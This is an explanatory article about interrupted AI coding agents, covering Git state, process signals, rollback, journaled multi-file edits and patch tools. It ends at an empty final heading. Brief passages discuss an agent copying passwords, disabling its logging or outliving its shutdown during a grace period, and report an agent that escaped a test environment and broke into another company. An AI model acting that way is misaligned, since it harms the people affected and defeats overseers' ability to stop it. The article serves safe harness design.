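# Half-finished changes left by interrupted AI coding agents, and how checkpoints and rollback deal with them

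## What a half-finished change is

An AI coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a program that uses a language model to work on a software project. A user types a request in ordinary language, and the agent reads and edits files and runs commands and tests, often for many steps without human intervention. If the agent stops partway, it can leave a change half-finished. For example, it may have changed a function while some of the code that calls it is still written for the old version.

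Programmers have always left work half done overnight, but they usually remember in the morning what they were doing. The user of an agent may never have known in such detail what the agent was doing.

### The loop of model call and tool call

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file. It also keeps nothing between calls, so the software around it, called the harness, has to resend the whole conversation each time (Willison, *How coding agents work*).

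*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex runs. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request and standing instructions and sends it to the model. The model answers with either a final message or a tool call, a request for one action such as running a shell command. The harness carries out the action, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model answers without a tool call. Everything from the user's message to that last answer is one turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code defines a turn the same way. Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a guide for developers who build on Claude Code, instead defines a turn as one pass through the cycle, so a limit of two turns there can end a run before the first edit.

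In this cycle, files change only when the harness runs a tool, according to the lecture slides in UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*. A plan to edit six files is therefore only text in the conversation until the agent's tool calls carry it out, one at a time. Claude Code runs tools that modify something one after another (read-only tools may run in parallel), so its changes have a definite order. The harness's conversation log preserves that order, but the log is stored in the user's home folder, outside the project, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Changes made by shell commands are harder to trace, because one command can rewrite any number of files and may return only some printed text and an exit status.

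Bolin also notes that the main product of a turn is often the code on disk, and that the closing message signals that the work is over. A halt is any stop before the task is complete, whether caused by a user, a limit, a monitor or a crash. After a halt, the code written so far remains on disk without a closing message.

### Where Git keeps a project's state

Most projects that agents work on use Git, a program that records versions of files. A folder that Git tracks is called a repository. When an agent is interrupted, the state of its unfinished work depends a good deal on which of Git's storage places holds the changes.

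A commit is a saved version. Willison's *Using Git with coding agents* describes it as a timestamped bundle of changes with a message and an author's name. The index, or staging area, holds what the next commit will contain. The command `git add` copies a file into the index as it is at that moment. The working tree is the project files as they are now on disk. A file in neither the last commit nor the index is untracked, so Git can detect it but has no copy of it. Ignored files, usually logs and build products, are untracked files whose names match patterns in `.gitignore`. Git also leaves them out of its normal listings.

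Git's glossary calls a working tree "dirty" when it contains modifications that have not been committed to the current branch. People mostly use two commands to inspect them. `git status` lists the names of modified, staged and untracked files. `git diff` prints the lines that differ between the working tree and the index, so it leaves out changes that are already staged, as Git's *Recording Changes to the Repository* explains. It also leaves out untracked files.

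Git can restore only what someone has stored in it. Kansas State University's *Staging and Committing* warns beginners that if they delete an untracked file, the repository has no saved version to restore. Willison writes that an agent can probably recover lost code, partly by using the reflog, Git's record of where its branches have pointed, but this advice applies only to code that someone has committed or stashed. tianpan.co's *Two Writers, One Working Tree* (2026), which discusses users and agents who share a folder, points out that the reflog doesn't cover edits that exist only in the working tree.

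### An example: adding a currency to `charge()`

Suppose a user asks an agent to add a currency argument to `charge()`, the function that bills customers in a small payment service. The task needs changes to six files. Before the agent starts, `api.py` contains one uncommitted line that the user wrote.

The agent uses the harness's edit tool to change `billing.py`, which defines the function, then to change `api.py` and create `0007.sql`. The new file is a migration, a script that alters the structure of a database, and it adds a currency column. The agent then changes `worker.py` with `sed`, a shell command that replaces text by pattern. Next it applies the migration to the local development database, which keeps its data outside the project folder, and starts the tests. A halt ends the run after a few tests have failed. The agent has not yet edited `reports.py` or `test_billing.py`.

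| Item | What the agent did | In `git status` | In `git diff` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `billing.py` | changed it with the edit tool | modified | yes |
| `api.py` | changed it with the edit tool | modified | yes, together with the user's line |
| `0007.sql` | created it with the edit tool | untracked | no |
| `worker.py` | changed it with `sed` | modified | yes |
| `reports.py` | nothing yet | no | no |
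| `test_billing.py` | nothing yet | no | no |
| development database | applied the migration | no | no |

### How many half-finished states there are

A change is atomic if it takes effect completely or not at all, so no one can see a partial result. The change to `charge()` is not atomic, and its intermediate states are easy to count.

If the agent changes the files in a known order, there are five partial states, with one to five files done. The example stopped in the fourth. If the order is unknown, each of the six files may independently be old or new, which gives 2^6 = 64 combinations. Two of those are the untouched project and the finished one, so 62 are partial. The database migration can have run only if `0007.sql` exists, so each of the 32 combinations with that file becomes two states, depending on whether the migration has run. Adding the 32 combinations without the file gives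 96 states, of which 94 are partial.

`git status` rules out most of these because it lists the files that differ from the last commit. But nothing in the repository records that the task involves six files, so `git status` can't show that `reports.py` and `test_billing.py` still need changes. The user's own line is also enough to make `api.py` count as modified, so `git status` would list that file in the same way even if the agent had never reached it.

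*Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (Shi, 2026) provides useful terms for half-finished changes, although it studies the search indexes that agents consult while they change code. It distinguishes complete-old answers, complete-new answers and mixed answers, which combine facts that never appeared together in any version of the repository. A complete-old answer is only out of date, but a mixed one can be mistaken for current because its most visible parts already reflect the edit. In 150 trials of an unprotected index, Shi saw one mixed answer, 0.8 milliseconds after an edit, and the index had caught up by 748 milliseconds. No background process completes a halted agent's changes, so its files stay mixed until somebody deals with them.

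### Partial and ambiguous

A repository is ambiguous when its contents do not show which changes are complete, who made them or whether to keep them. Being ambiguous is different from being partial. A half-done change is clear if its commit message names the two remaining files, while a finished change can look like a fragment.

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) set an agent to work on 75 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark, and interrupted it at fixed points, such as the first edit to the source code or the first edit after a failed check. Of the 181 interrupted repositories this produced, the benchmark's official tests showed that 110 still needed work, 10 had lost behaviour that used to function, and 61 were already correct. Because the researchers chose the stopping points, the one-third that were correct is not an estimate of how often ordinary interruptions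 happen after the work is done. It does show that an interruption is weak evidence that the code is incomplete. Someone looking at a stopped agent normally doesn't have the official tests that the researchers used to sort the cases.

The project's own tests are a poor substitute in the middle of a change. In the example, `test_billing.py` still calls `charge()` without a currency. If the new argument is required, those calls fail even if everything the agent wrote is right, and failures from a real mistake, such as a `sed` pattern that also matched the wrong line, would appear in the same list. If the argument is optional, the old calls still work, and the tests may pass with two files still to change. The files also don't record which tests the agent ran or how it interpreted the results. KC and Budathoki found that takeovers from the files alone took the most steps when the halt came after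 a failed check and a first attempt to fix it, where that missing history was longest.

Authorship is just as hard to recover. `git diff` shows the user's line in `api.py` and the agent's lines as the same kind of addition, possibly in the same block. `git blame` names the author of each line in a file, but it takes the names from commits. *blame*, Keller's note to a change in that command, explains that uncommitted lines in the working tree get the author "Not Committed Yet", so the user's and the agent's lines are labeled the same way. *Choose Your Own Adventure* (Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo, 2026) reports interviews with eight developers who use AI assistants, one of whom complained that uncommitted code was interleaved with new AI code, with no easy way to separate the two later. The user in the example could have avoided this by running `git add api.py` before the agent started. The user's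 line would then be in the index, and `git diff` would show only later changes, until someone or the agent staged the file again.

The files don't show what the agent intended. In *The Interrupted Session Problem*, Bob (2026), itself an autonomous AI agent, describes inheriting more than ten modified files from a session that ran out of time. The diff showed a configuration file going back to an older version of a code checker, which could have been deliberate or half of a larger update. It also showed that a link to a shared package had become an ordinary folder. Git counted the link as a deleted tracked file and the folder as untracked, so committing the deletion without the folder would have broken the package. The payment example carries the same risk. The common shortcut `git commit -a` stages only files that Git already tracks, so it would commit the three modified files, including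 the user's line, and leave out `0007.sql`.

### Going back

The obvious way to deal with a half-finished change like this is to return to an earlier state. A checkpoint is a saved copy of chosen state, and rollback is the return to it. Git can restore `api.py` from the last commit, but that removes the user's line along with the agent's lines. A checkpoint from just before the agent's first edit would keep the user's line. Several products, including Claude Code, save some kind of checkpoint automatically.

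What a restore can undo then depends on what the copy includes. *AgentRewind* (2026) calls this the recovery boundary, and its own boundary is the project's directory tree. A restore deletes the files that the agent created, reverts the ones it modified and brings back the ones it deleted. In the example, that would undo the changes to all six files but leave the currency column in the database. The project would then have old code with a new database, which is another mixed state, and one it was never in while the agent was working. *Returning to Development States* (2026) notes that agents also install packages, start services and fill databases, while a Git diff preserves only changes to files under version control.

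Not everyone who stops an agent wants to undo its work. In a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *Interrupting the agent mid-work automatically reverts all work done so far*, a user describes losing important work several times because the stop button also undid the agent's changes. The user explains that people sometimes stop an agent because it has begun to do something they don't want, or because they need to examine something before it continues. In those cases, the work done so far is wholly or partly good. Four of the six files in the payment example may also be fine.

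### When the edited files are in use

The half-finished change described so far sits in a folder, where it can confuse people but cannot do much else. Production software normally works this way, because changes in the working tree reach customers only through a separate release step.

Some files take effect as soon as they change. Many development servers reload whenever a file in the project folder is saved, and tianpan.co describes how an agent's edits trigger rebuilds halfway through a change and produce test results for a state that neither the user nor the agent intended. On a small website or an internal tool, the working tree may even be the live version of the program, in which case each of the five partial states is live for a while. If the new argument is required, every payment through the API fails between the edit to `billing.py` and the edit to `api.py`. In an uninterrupted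 run, that might last a few seconds.

A halt leaves the files in one of those states until somebody intervenes, and the state in the example could be worse than an outright failure. Payments go through in several currencies, but the unchanged `reports.py` adds euros to dollars and shows the total without an error. The background process that runs `worker.py` may have loaded the old code before `sed` changed the file, and if so, it keeps using that code until someone restarts it. New payment records accumulate in the meantime. Stopping the agent is therefore not necessarily the cautious choice when files are in live use, because one more minute of work might have left the site in a consistent state.

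## How an agent is stopped and what each kind of stop leaves

In the payment example, the agent stopped while the tests were running. The cause of a halt affects what it leaves behind, because the cause largely determines where in the loop the agent stops and whether the harness is still running to clean up.

| Cause | Where the agent usually is | The harness afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| User interrupt | anywhere, often in a long command | still running |
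| Limit on passes through the loop, tokens or cost | between tool calls | still running, or exits normally |
| Timeout on the whole job | anywhere | usually killed too |
| Lost connection to the model | waiting for an answer | still running |
| Lost connection to a remote machine | anywhere | often ends with the connection |
| Crash or power failure | anywhere | gone |
| Automatic shutdown by a monitor | anywhere | depends on what the monitor shuts down |

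Stops caused by limits tend to be the tidiest, because a harness normally checks limits between tool calls, when no command is running. But the limit on the length of a single answer can cut the model off while it is writing a tool call. The harness can't carry out an incomplete call, so the edit the model was writing never reaches the disk.

When a single command times out, the harness ends it, reports the timeout to the model and carries on, so the agent is not halted. The command may still leave the same half-finished changes as a halt would.

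A monitor is a program, often a second AI model, that checks what an agent does and can trigger an automatic shutdown. The effect of the shutdown depends on where it acts. If the company that runs the model cuts off access, a harness on the user's computer receives an error. The agent can't start anything new, but a command it has already started keeps running.

Agents also stop to ask questions. These stops fall between tool calls and come with a message about what is missing, so they leave much less to guess at. An agent may also give up on a task partway. In the constitution for its Claude models, a document on how they should behave, Anthropic writes that Claude should never treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe, and that failing to complete legitimate tasks is one of the direct downsides. The passage is about unhelpfulness in general, but it also applies to an agent that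 quits with four of six files done.

### How often users interrupt

User interrupts are the kind of stop with the best figures. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted about 4.5% of turns, and the rate stayed between 3.5% and 5.2% whatever share of the code the agent wrote. The whole collection averages about 13 prompts per session, so if the same rate held throughout, there would be slightly more than one interruption for every two sessions.

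Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has a similar figure for newcomers. Users with around ten Claude Code sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Automatic approval of all actions also rose with experience, from roughly 20% of sessions among newer users to over 40% by the 750th session.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before the agent takes it, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Rejecting a proposed edit stops the agent while no tool is running, but an interruption may come in the middle of a command, after a series of edits that nobody has reviewed, so it is more likely to leave changes half-finished. If people continue to move from approving to interrupting, stops of this second kind should become more common.

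Most turns are too short to leave much unfinished work if they are stopped. The median was about 20 seconds in SWE-chat and about 45 seconds in Anthropic's data, and nine out of ten turns in SWE-chat ended in under a minute and a half. But one turn in a thousand in SWE-chat ran longer than 55 minutes. In Anthropic's data, the same measure (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

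The interruption rate doesn't measure how often agents leave changes half-finished. The most common specific request in SWE-chat was to explain existing code, and an agent that has only read files leaves nothing to repair. But when Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings, one of the most common failures was an interruption that ended the session before the agent had delivered anything useful. The rates also leave out crashes, timeouts and exhausted budgets. The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters who chose to install a logging tool, so other users may interrupt more or less often.

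### What happens during a cancellation

An edit to a file takes milliseconds, while a test suite can take minutes. A user who presses stop is therefore much more likely to interrupt the model's text generation or a long-running command than a file edit. Shell commands also make up more than 45% of tool calls in SWE-chat.

Cancelling is simple while the model is writing, because the harness closes the connection and an incomplete tool call has no effect on the project. If a command is running, as in the payment example, the harness has to end a separate program, and several things can go wrong.

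On Linux and macOS, the harness stops a program by having the operating system send it a signal, a short numbered notice. A program can catch some signals, including SIGINT, which Ctrl-C sends, and SIGTERM, the usual request to exit. It can then finish writing a file, delete its temporary files and close its connections, or it can ignore the request. No program can catch or ignore SIGKILL, which makes the operating system end the program immediately. Software that manages other programs therefore often sends SIGTERM, waits a few seconds and sends SIGKILL to any that are still running.

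After SIGKILL, the operating system frees the program's memory, closes its files and releases its network ports. But it doesn't complete half-written files or delete temporary ones, and any data the program still held in memory is lost.

A command also rarely runs as a single process. In the payment example, the shell starts a test runner, which might start several workers and a temporary copy of the payment service to test against. Killing the shell does not by itself kill the others. The harness can signal a process group (a set of related processes) at once, but background servers often move to a new group. The signal then does not reach them, and they keep running after their parent process is gone.

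Some processes were never children of the shell. If the test command uses Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers, to start a database, Docker's background service launches it, so killing the test command may leave the database running. A harness can avoid part of this problem by running all of the agent's commands inside one container, because the operating system ends every process in a container when the container's main process ends.

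The project's files are certain to stop changing only once every process that could write to them has ended. A harness that shows "interrupted" as soon as it cuts off the model may do so too early, because a code generator that is still running, for instance, could overwrite a file the user has already begun to repair. The harness should also record the cancellation in the conversation, so that it is in the model's context if work resumes.

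### What a cancellation can leave

| Leftover | How a halt produces it | In `git status` | What can go wrong later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated file | a command emptied the file and did not finish refilling it | modified, if Git tracks the file | the program fails, or data is missing |
| Stale Git lock | SIGKILL ended a Git command during an update | no | Git refuses to stage or commit |
| Open merge | the agent stopped before it resolved a conflict | yes | a careless commit completes the merge |
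| Live test server | a background process outlived its command | no | new tests run against old code |
| Outdated test cache | SIGKILL ended the test runner before it saved its results | usually no | a rerun covers the wrong tests |

Truncated files often come from the shell operator `>`, which sends a command's output to a file. The shell empties that file before the command begins. If a script takes a minute to generate a list of currencies and is halted after ten seconds, the old list is gone and the new one may be empty or incomplete. `git status` would list the file as modified, just as it would a file that the agent had finished. Some commands avoid this problem. The usual Linux version of `sed`, for example, writes a new copy and then swaps it in, so a halt during the change to `worker.py` would leave the old file intact.

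Git protects its index in a similar way. Before a Git command changes the index, it creates a file called `index.lock` so that no other command can write at the same time. It removes the lock when it finishes or when a catchable signal ends it early. After SIGKILL or a power failure, the lock stays, and the next `git add` or `git commit` fails with an error. The index itself is normally undamaged, and the remedy is to delete the lock, which is safe only if no Git process is still using it. After a messy cancellation, somebody has to check this first, because a resumed agent that deletes the file to clear the error may be removing the lock of a process that is still running.

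When two versions of a file conflict, `git merge` writes both into the file, with marker lines around them, and exits on its own. The merge stays open until someone resolves the conflict. If the agent halts at this point, `git status` reports the unfinished merge, which makes it one of the easier leftovers to spot. But running `git commit -a` stages the files with the marker lines still in them and records the merge as finished. `git merge --abort` goes back to the state before the merge, but it can't always reconstruct changes that were uncommitted when the merge began.

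A test server that is still running is harder to notice. The temporary payment service loaded its code when it started and keeps that version in memory even if the files change. The next test run may fail with an error message because the old server still occupies the network port. If the tests connect to the old server instead, they return results for code that is no longer on disk, and an agent could spend many steps repairing a fault it has already fixed.

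A smaller problem is an out-of-date test cache. pytest, a widely used test runner for Python, saves a list of failed tests at the end of each run so that it can rerun just those. If SIGKILL ends the run in the payment example after a few failures, the list is still the one from the run before, and rerunning "the last failures" would skip the tests that had just failed. Projects usually tell Git to ignore such caches, so `git status` doesn't list them and a restore from the last commit doesn't change them.

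### Kill, wait or revert

A harness designer has to choose how the harness stops an agent. It can kill everything at once, let the work reach a safe point with a deadline in case it never does, or stop the agent and then automatically put the files back as they were.

Killing an agent immediately is the quickest way to stop it and needs no cooperation from the programs involved, but it is also the most likely to leave truncated files and stale locks. In the payment example, this would do little damage because all four changed files were already complete when the tests began. A kill during a Git operation or a database migration could do more harm.

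A stop can also wait for a safe point, but "safe" can mean two things. The first is a point between two tool calls, when every file written by the agent's own tools is complete. Reaching it usually takes a few seconds, or as long as the current command runs, but the change to `charge()` is still half-finished. The second is a point where the whole project is consistent. If the new currency argument is required, that is true only before the first edit and after the last, so the agent has to finish the task to get there. A short deadline can't guarantee that, because an agent 20 minutes into a 55-minute turn may still need a long time.

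The user may also not want to wait. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, and in 17% of them the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. A hung test run never reaches a safe point, so the harness has to kill the command anyway once the deadline passes.

Automatic reversion is meant to return the code to a state that somebody has seen before, which is attractive for a job that runs overnight unattended. *Interrupting the agent mid-work automatically reverts all work done so far*, a Cursor user's bug report, describes the drawback. Pressing the stop button could undo half an hour of the agent's work, sometimes without the user noticing. Bugs that the agent had fixed came back several prompts later, when the user no longer knew which changes had disappeared.

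The user also points out that Cursor already had a rollback button next to each prompt for anyone who wanted to discard the work. The forum reply acknowledged the problem and suggested small Git commits in the meantime. The user was soon committing at every step for fear of losing something.

This is one person's experience with a version from November 2025, but the reasons Anthropic found for interruptions suggest it would not be rare. In 7% of cases the user had received enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% the user wanted to do the next step personally, such as testing or committing. Automatic reversion would often throw away work these users meant to build on. The largest group, 32%, interrupted to supply missing context or a correction. Some would want to start again, but many probably wanted to keep most of the agent's changes. Only 5% were changing the requirements.

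Automatic reversion seems a poor default when a user is present. If the harness keeps the changed files and offers a visible way to restore the earlier versions, the user can revert with one click, whereas an unwanted reversion can waste half an hour. This may not hold when nobody is present. In either case, the harness must make sure the agent's processes have ended before it restores anything, because any process still running can overwrite the restored files.

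### When the agent is the problem

A ten-second grace period lets a well-behaved agent close its files, but it is risky when a monitor is stopping an agent that seems to be copying passwords or disabling its own logging. In that time, the agent could send data out, delete evidence or start a background process that keeps running after the agent is stopped.

The harness can give the grace period to the running command and not to the model. It refuses all new tool calls immediately and only lets the current command exit in an orderly way. This removes most of the risk when the command is an ordinary test runner, but it doesn't help if the agent wrote the script that is running. A script that catches SIGTERM can take any action in response, so the grace period gives suspect code a few more seconds to run.

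A harness can also freeze the work with the signal SIGSTOP, which pauses a process without ending it and which a program can't catch or ignore. A person can then examine the state and decide whether to let the process continue or kill it. But half-written files stay half-written, the paused process still holds its locks and ports, and programs at the other end of its network connections may time out. As with killing, the harness has to reach every child process.

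A harness can also block an agent's dangerous actions and allow the rest. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, proposed that users be able to halt one category of actions, for example by revoking an agent's access to financial credentials, as well as the whole agent. Cutting off a coding agent's network access and credentials before a short period of local cleanup would make the cleanup much less risky, though the agent could still damage any files it can write to.

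None of these methods gives clean files and an immediate stop in every case. The sensible choice depends on why someone is stopping the agent, but the stop button usually provides no way to give a reason. A user who is correcting a misunderstanding can wait for `git commit` to finish. When a monitor has detected an intrusion, stopping immediately matters more than avoiding a stale lock.

### Norms for a graceful stop

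A 2023 paper by Shavit and colleagues set out much of the present thinking on how agents should stop. They suggested that companies that deploy agents might have to guarantee users a "graceful shutdown procedure" at any time, and recognised that stopping in the middle of a sequence is the difficult case. In their example, an agent arranging a meeting for five people has sent two invitations when somebody turns it off. They proposed preparing a fallback in advance, such as a script, already running, that tells the two invitees that the meeting may not happen. Such a fallback also works when the agent crashes, because it doesn't rely on the agent.

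In the payment example, the fallback might be a saved copy of the files and a note that names all six. Once the agent has run the migration, restoring the files is no longer enough, and the fallback would also need a script to remove the currency column. The fallback therefore has to change as the work proceeds. Shavit and colleagues warned that fallbacks would be hard to maintain as sequences of actions grew more complex. They added that a graceful fallback might sometimes require an agent, perhaps a separate one. That agent would have to understand the half-finished change, which is difficult when the repository is ambiguous.

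The paper also held that an agent should not be able to block or tamper with its own shutdown, and that shutting it down should stop any sub-agents (other agents it has started). If a halt reaches only the main agent, a sub-agent may go on editing the same files. Sub-agents are now common. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, the agent delegated at least one task to a sub-agent.

Shavit and colleagues allowed for exceptions to shutting down a malfunctioning agent. If the agent is helping in a life-threatening emergency, for example, shutting it down could do more harm than good. Stopping an agent that has half-updated a live payment service poses a much milder version of the same problem.

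The EU's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or an equivalent control, bringing it "to a halt in a safe state". The article doesn't define a safe state. For software, it could mean that no process is still running, that every file is whole, or that the program works, and the payment example shows how much these conditions differ.

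The rule covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as certain systems used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Editing a payment service does not by itself put a general coding agent in that class. The rule does not yet apply to anyone, because an amendment in July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems under the product laws listed in Annex I.

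Companies and lawmakers have lately been more concerned with whether they can stop an agent fast enough than with what the stop leaves behind. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI told two members of the US Congress, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, that its engineers are developing "automated shutdown capabilities". OpenAI sent the letter after one of its agents got out of a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

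At the time of the letter, in September 2026, people still stopped agents manually. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that automated alerts page OpenAI's researchers and security engineers, who pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

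More than 99% of the turns in SWE-chat took less than the thirty-minute delay, although the agents that OpenAI tests internally may run for much longer than a developer's assistant. The delay protects legitimate work from false alarms. A faster automatic system would have to accept more false alarms, each of which would leave somebody with a half-finished change, or become better at distinguishing them from real problems.

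Governments are also acquiring powers to stop a model for all its users. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill still in committee in September 2026, would let the US homeland security secretary order a model shut down after certain incidents. The Next Web notes that the European Commission gained a comparable power on 2 August 2026, to order limits on a general-purpose model in the EU or make the provider withdraw it from the market. If such an order took effect without notice, every coding agent that relied on the model would halt at its next request, leaving files on thousands of computers in whatever state they had reached.

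## Edits and commands that apply completely or not at all

Operating systems provide a reliable way to prevent the truncated files that can result when an agent is halted. Ensuring that edits to several files either all apply or none do takes more work, and the editing tools of several coding agents do only part of that work.

### Replacing one file

To change `billing.py` safely, a harness leaves the old file alone until the replacement is complete. It writes the new contents to a temporary file, flushes that file (forces the operating system to write it to disk immediately) and renames it to `billing.py`. If the harness halts before the rename, the old file is intact and a stray temporary file is left behind, while after the rename the new file is in place. Codex Patcher, a tool for editing Rust code, lists this sequence among its safety features.

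The method works because a folder is essentially a list of names, each pointing to a file's contents. A rename changes where the name points and copies no data, so a large file takes no longer than a small one. According to the Linux manual's *rename(2)* page, the replacement is atomic, so no other program can find the name missing. The temporary file must be on the same mounted filesystem as the original, so harnesses usually put it in the same folder. A rename across filesystems fails because the data would have to be copied.

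The flush protects against power failures and operating system crashes. An operating system holds recent writes in memory before saving them to disk, and may save them in a different order. Without the flush, a power failure could occur after the new name is saved but before the contents are, leaving an empty `billing.py`. Killing the harness does not cause this, because the operating system still holds the data and saves it later.

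When a rename replaces a file, the harness has to copy the old file's permissions to the new one. If `billing.py` is a symbolic link, a name that redirects to a file elsewhere, the rename replaces the link with an ordinary file and leaves the file it pointed to unchanged. On NFS, a common system for network drives, a rename can report an error after it has succeeded, so a harness should check the file before trying again.

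A rename call takes one old path and one new path. To replace six files, a harness has to make six calls, and a halt can come between any two. Linux can also exchange two folders in one call, so a harness could prepare a changed copy of the entire project and swap it in. But programs already running in the old folder would stay there, and the new folder would lack anything the user had saved in the old one since the copy was made. To change several files in place, a harness needs a record of what it is doing.

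### Replacing several files with a journal

Databases have the same problem, because one payment may change several parts of a database at once. SQLite, a database program that many applications include, solves it with a rollback journal, a file that holds the old contents until the change is complete. A harness could apply the same method to the six files of the `charge()` change:

1. It works out the new contents of all six files in memory and checks that every hunk fits. A hunk is one block of changed lines, usually with a few unchanged lines around it that show where it belongs. If any hunk does not fit, the harness stops here.
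2. It writes a journal with the six paths and the old contents, noting that `0007.sql` did not exist. It flushes the journal, marks it complete and flushes it again.
3. It replaces the files one at a time, using a temporary file and a rename for each, and flushes the changes.
4. It deletes the journal. The change counts as done from this moment.

After a crash, the harness looks for a journal before it does anything else.

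| When the halt came | What is on disk | What the harness does on restart |
|---|---|---|
| during the checks | six old files | nothing |
| while writing the journal | six old files, incomplete journal | deletes the journal |
| while replacing files | a mixture, complete journal | puts the old contents back |
| just before deleting the journal | six new files, complete journal | puts the old contents back |
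| after deleting the journal | six new files | nothing |

Restoring the old contents removes `0007.sql` and keeps the user's uncommitted line in `api.py`, because that line was in the file when the harness wrote the journal. In the fourth row, the harness discards six correct files, but it could finish the change instead if the journal also held the new contents. Either kind of recovery has to be idempotent, meaning that running it twice has the same result as running it once, because a second power failure might interrupt it.

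Most halts don't require this recovery. A limit on tokens or cost normally takes effect between tool calls, so it can't interrupt any of the four steps. After a user interrupt, the harness can finish replacing the files. A full disk or a permission error may stop the harness in step 2 or 3, but the harness can then undo the change immediately. A power failure, a harness crash or a job timeout that kills the harness can happen at any step and leave a journal for the harness to read when it next starts.

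SQLite also has an advantage over a harness because programs read an SQLite database through SQLite's own code, which locks the file during a change and repairs any interrupted change before reading. A compiler or test runner opens source files directly, so it can read three new files and three old ones while the harness is working. After a crash, it reads that mixture until somebody restarts the harness. A user who starts repairing the files by hand in the meantime could lose that work when the harness restarts. To prevent this, the recovery code could compare each file with the old and new versions and ask the user about any file that matches neither.

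### How editors handle a failed edit

Code editors faced this problem before agents did. The Language Server Protocol is a standard that lets an editor communicate with a separate program that analyses code. When a user renames a function, that program can send the editor one set of changes covering every file that uses the function. Microsoft's source file *FailureHandlingKind.cs* lists four ways an editor can handle a failure partway through the set.

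Suppose an editor receives all six changes to the payment service at once and the fifth, to `reports.py`, fails.

| Mode | Rule | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| `abort` | stop and keep what is done | four files changed |
| `transactional` | all changes succeed or none apply | no files changed |
| `textOnlyTransactional` | `transactional` for text changes alone, otherwise `abort` | four files changed |
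| `undo` | try to reverse what is done, without a guarantee | no files changed, if the reversal works |

Under `textOnlyTransactional`, creating, renaming or deleting even one file puts the whole set of edits under the weaker rule, so the rule applies to this change, which creates `0007.sql`. Many ordinary programming tasks add a file, so an agent that relies on this mode would often lose the protection on its larger changes. The definitions of the modes also don't cover a crash of the editor itself.

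### What agents' patch tools do

The patch tools of coding agents vary in the same way. Codex's tool, in a version from April 2026, writes each file in place, one after another. claudette, an agent that runs on local models, prepares every file in memory before writing any. Chimera's *apply_patch*, part of a Python toolkit for agents, and modulex's *patchapply* (2026), a Go package, also keep the old contents in memory so they can undo a change that fails.

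| Tool | The patch does not fit a later file | A write fails partway | The process dies partway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | earlier files stay changed | earlier files stay changed | earlier files stay changed, one may be truncated |
| claudette | nothing changes | earlier files stay changed | earlier files stay changed |
| Chimera | nothing changes | it undoes the earlier changes | earlier files stay changed |
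| modulex | nothing changes | it undoes the earlier changes | earlier files stay changed |

The Codex source also contains a separate check that can reject an unsuitable patch before it is applied. A harness that runs this check first avoids most failures of the kind in the first column, but the loop that writes the files cannot undo any changes.

claudette's tool description promises the model that either all hunks apply or nothing changes. A comment in its source concedes that if a rename fails partway, "we can't fully roll back". The comment goes on to argue that the tool's dry run, which checks a patch without writing it, is a bigger benefit than a complete commit procedure would be. That is probably true of checking in general, since a hunk that doesn't fit must be far more common than a failed rename. But a normal run already performs the same checks before its first write, and a dry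 run never attempts a rename, so it can't reveal the failure that the comment describes. claudette also doesn't flush its temporary files.

Chimera's documentation states that there is no partial outcome. This holds for errors that the program catches, such as a full disk, provided the undo succeeds. If something kills the process, the old contents held in its memory, which the undo needs, are lost. The documentation for modulex guarantees only that its function never returns with a batch partly applied. That remains true if the process is killed, because the function never returns, but the batch may leave some files changed and others not.

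modulex keeps the old contents out of any saved journal on purpose, because they may include passwords or keys. A journal on disk does have this cost, although a harness can limit it by restricting who may read the file and deleting it promptly. The package also refuses to delete files without approval. Its documentation reasons that a crash could make a deletion permanent, whereas the journal always retains the contents of an overwritten file. Since that journal is only in memory, a crash would lose the overwritten contents as well. Nothing in the modulex project used the package when this version came out in August 2026.

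The tests for *vtcode-core 0.98.4*, the core library of another agent, VT Code, check that the original file survives when a hunk doesn't match and when the agent tries to move a file into a folder it has no permission to write to. The tests simulate errors but not the process being killed, so they can't fill in the last column of the table for this tool.

OpenAI's *Apply Patch* guide describes an interface in which each call from the model creates, updates or deletes one file. The guide tells developers who build their own harness to choose between all-or-nothing behaviour and separate success or failure for each file, and suggests making backups or working in a scratch copy. A harness could collect all the calls in one answer from the model and apply them as a batch, but the batch couldn't include edits that the model has not yet requested.

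For most harnesses, checking the whole patch before applying it is the most valuable of these protections, because it takes little work and deals with the most common failure. Undoing a failed write also helps. A journal on disk matters only if the process dies during the few milliseconds when it is replacing files, which should be rare. A power failure can extend that period, however, by losing writes that the operating system had not yet saved to disk.

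### A recovery test with real process kills

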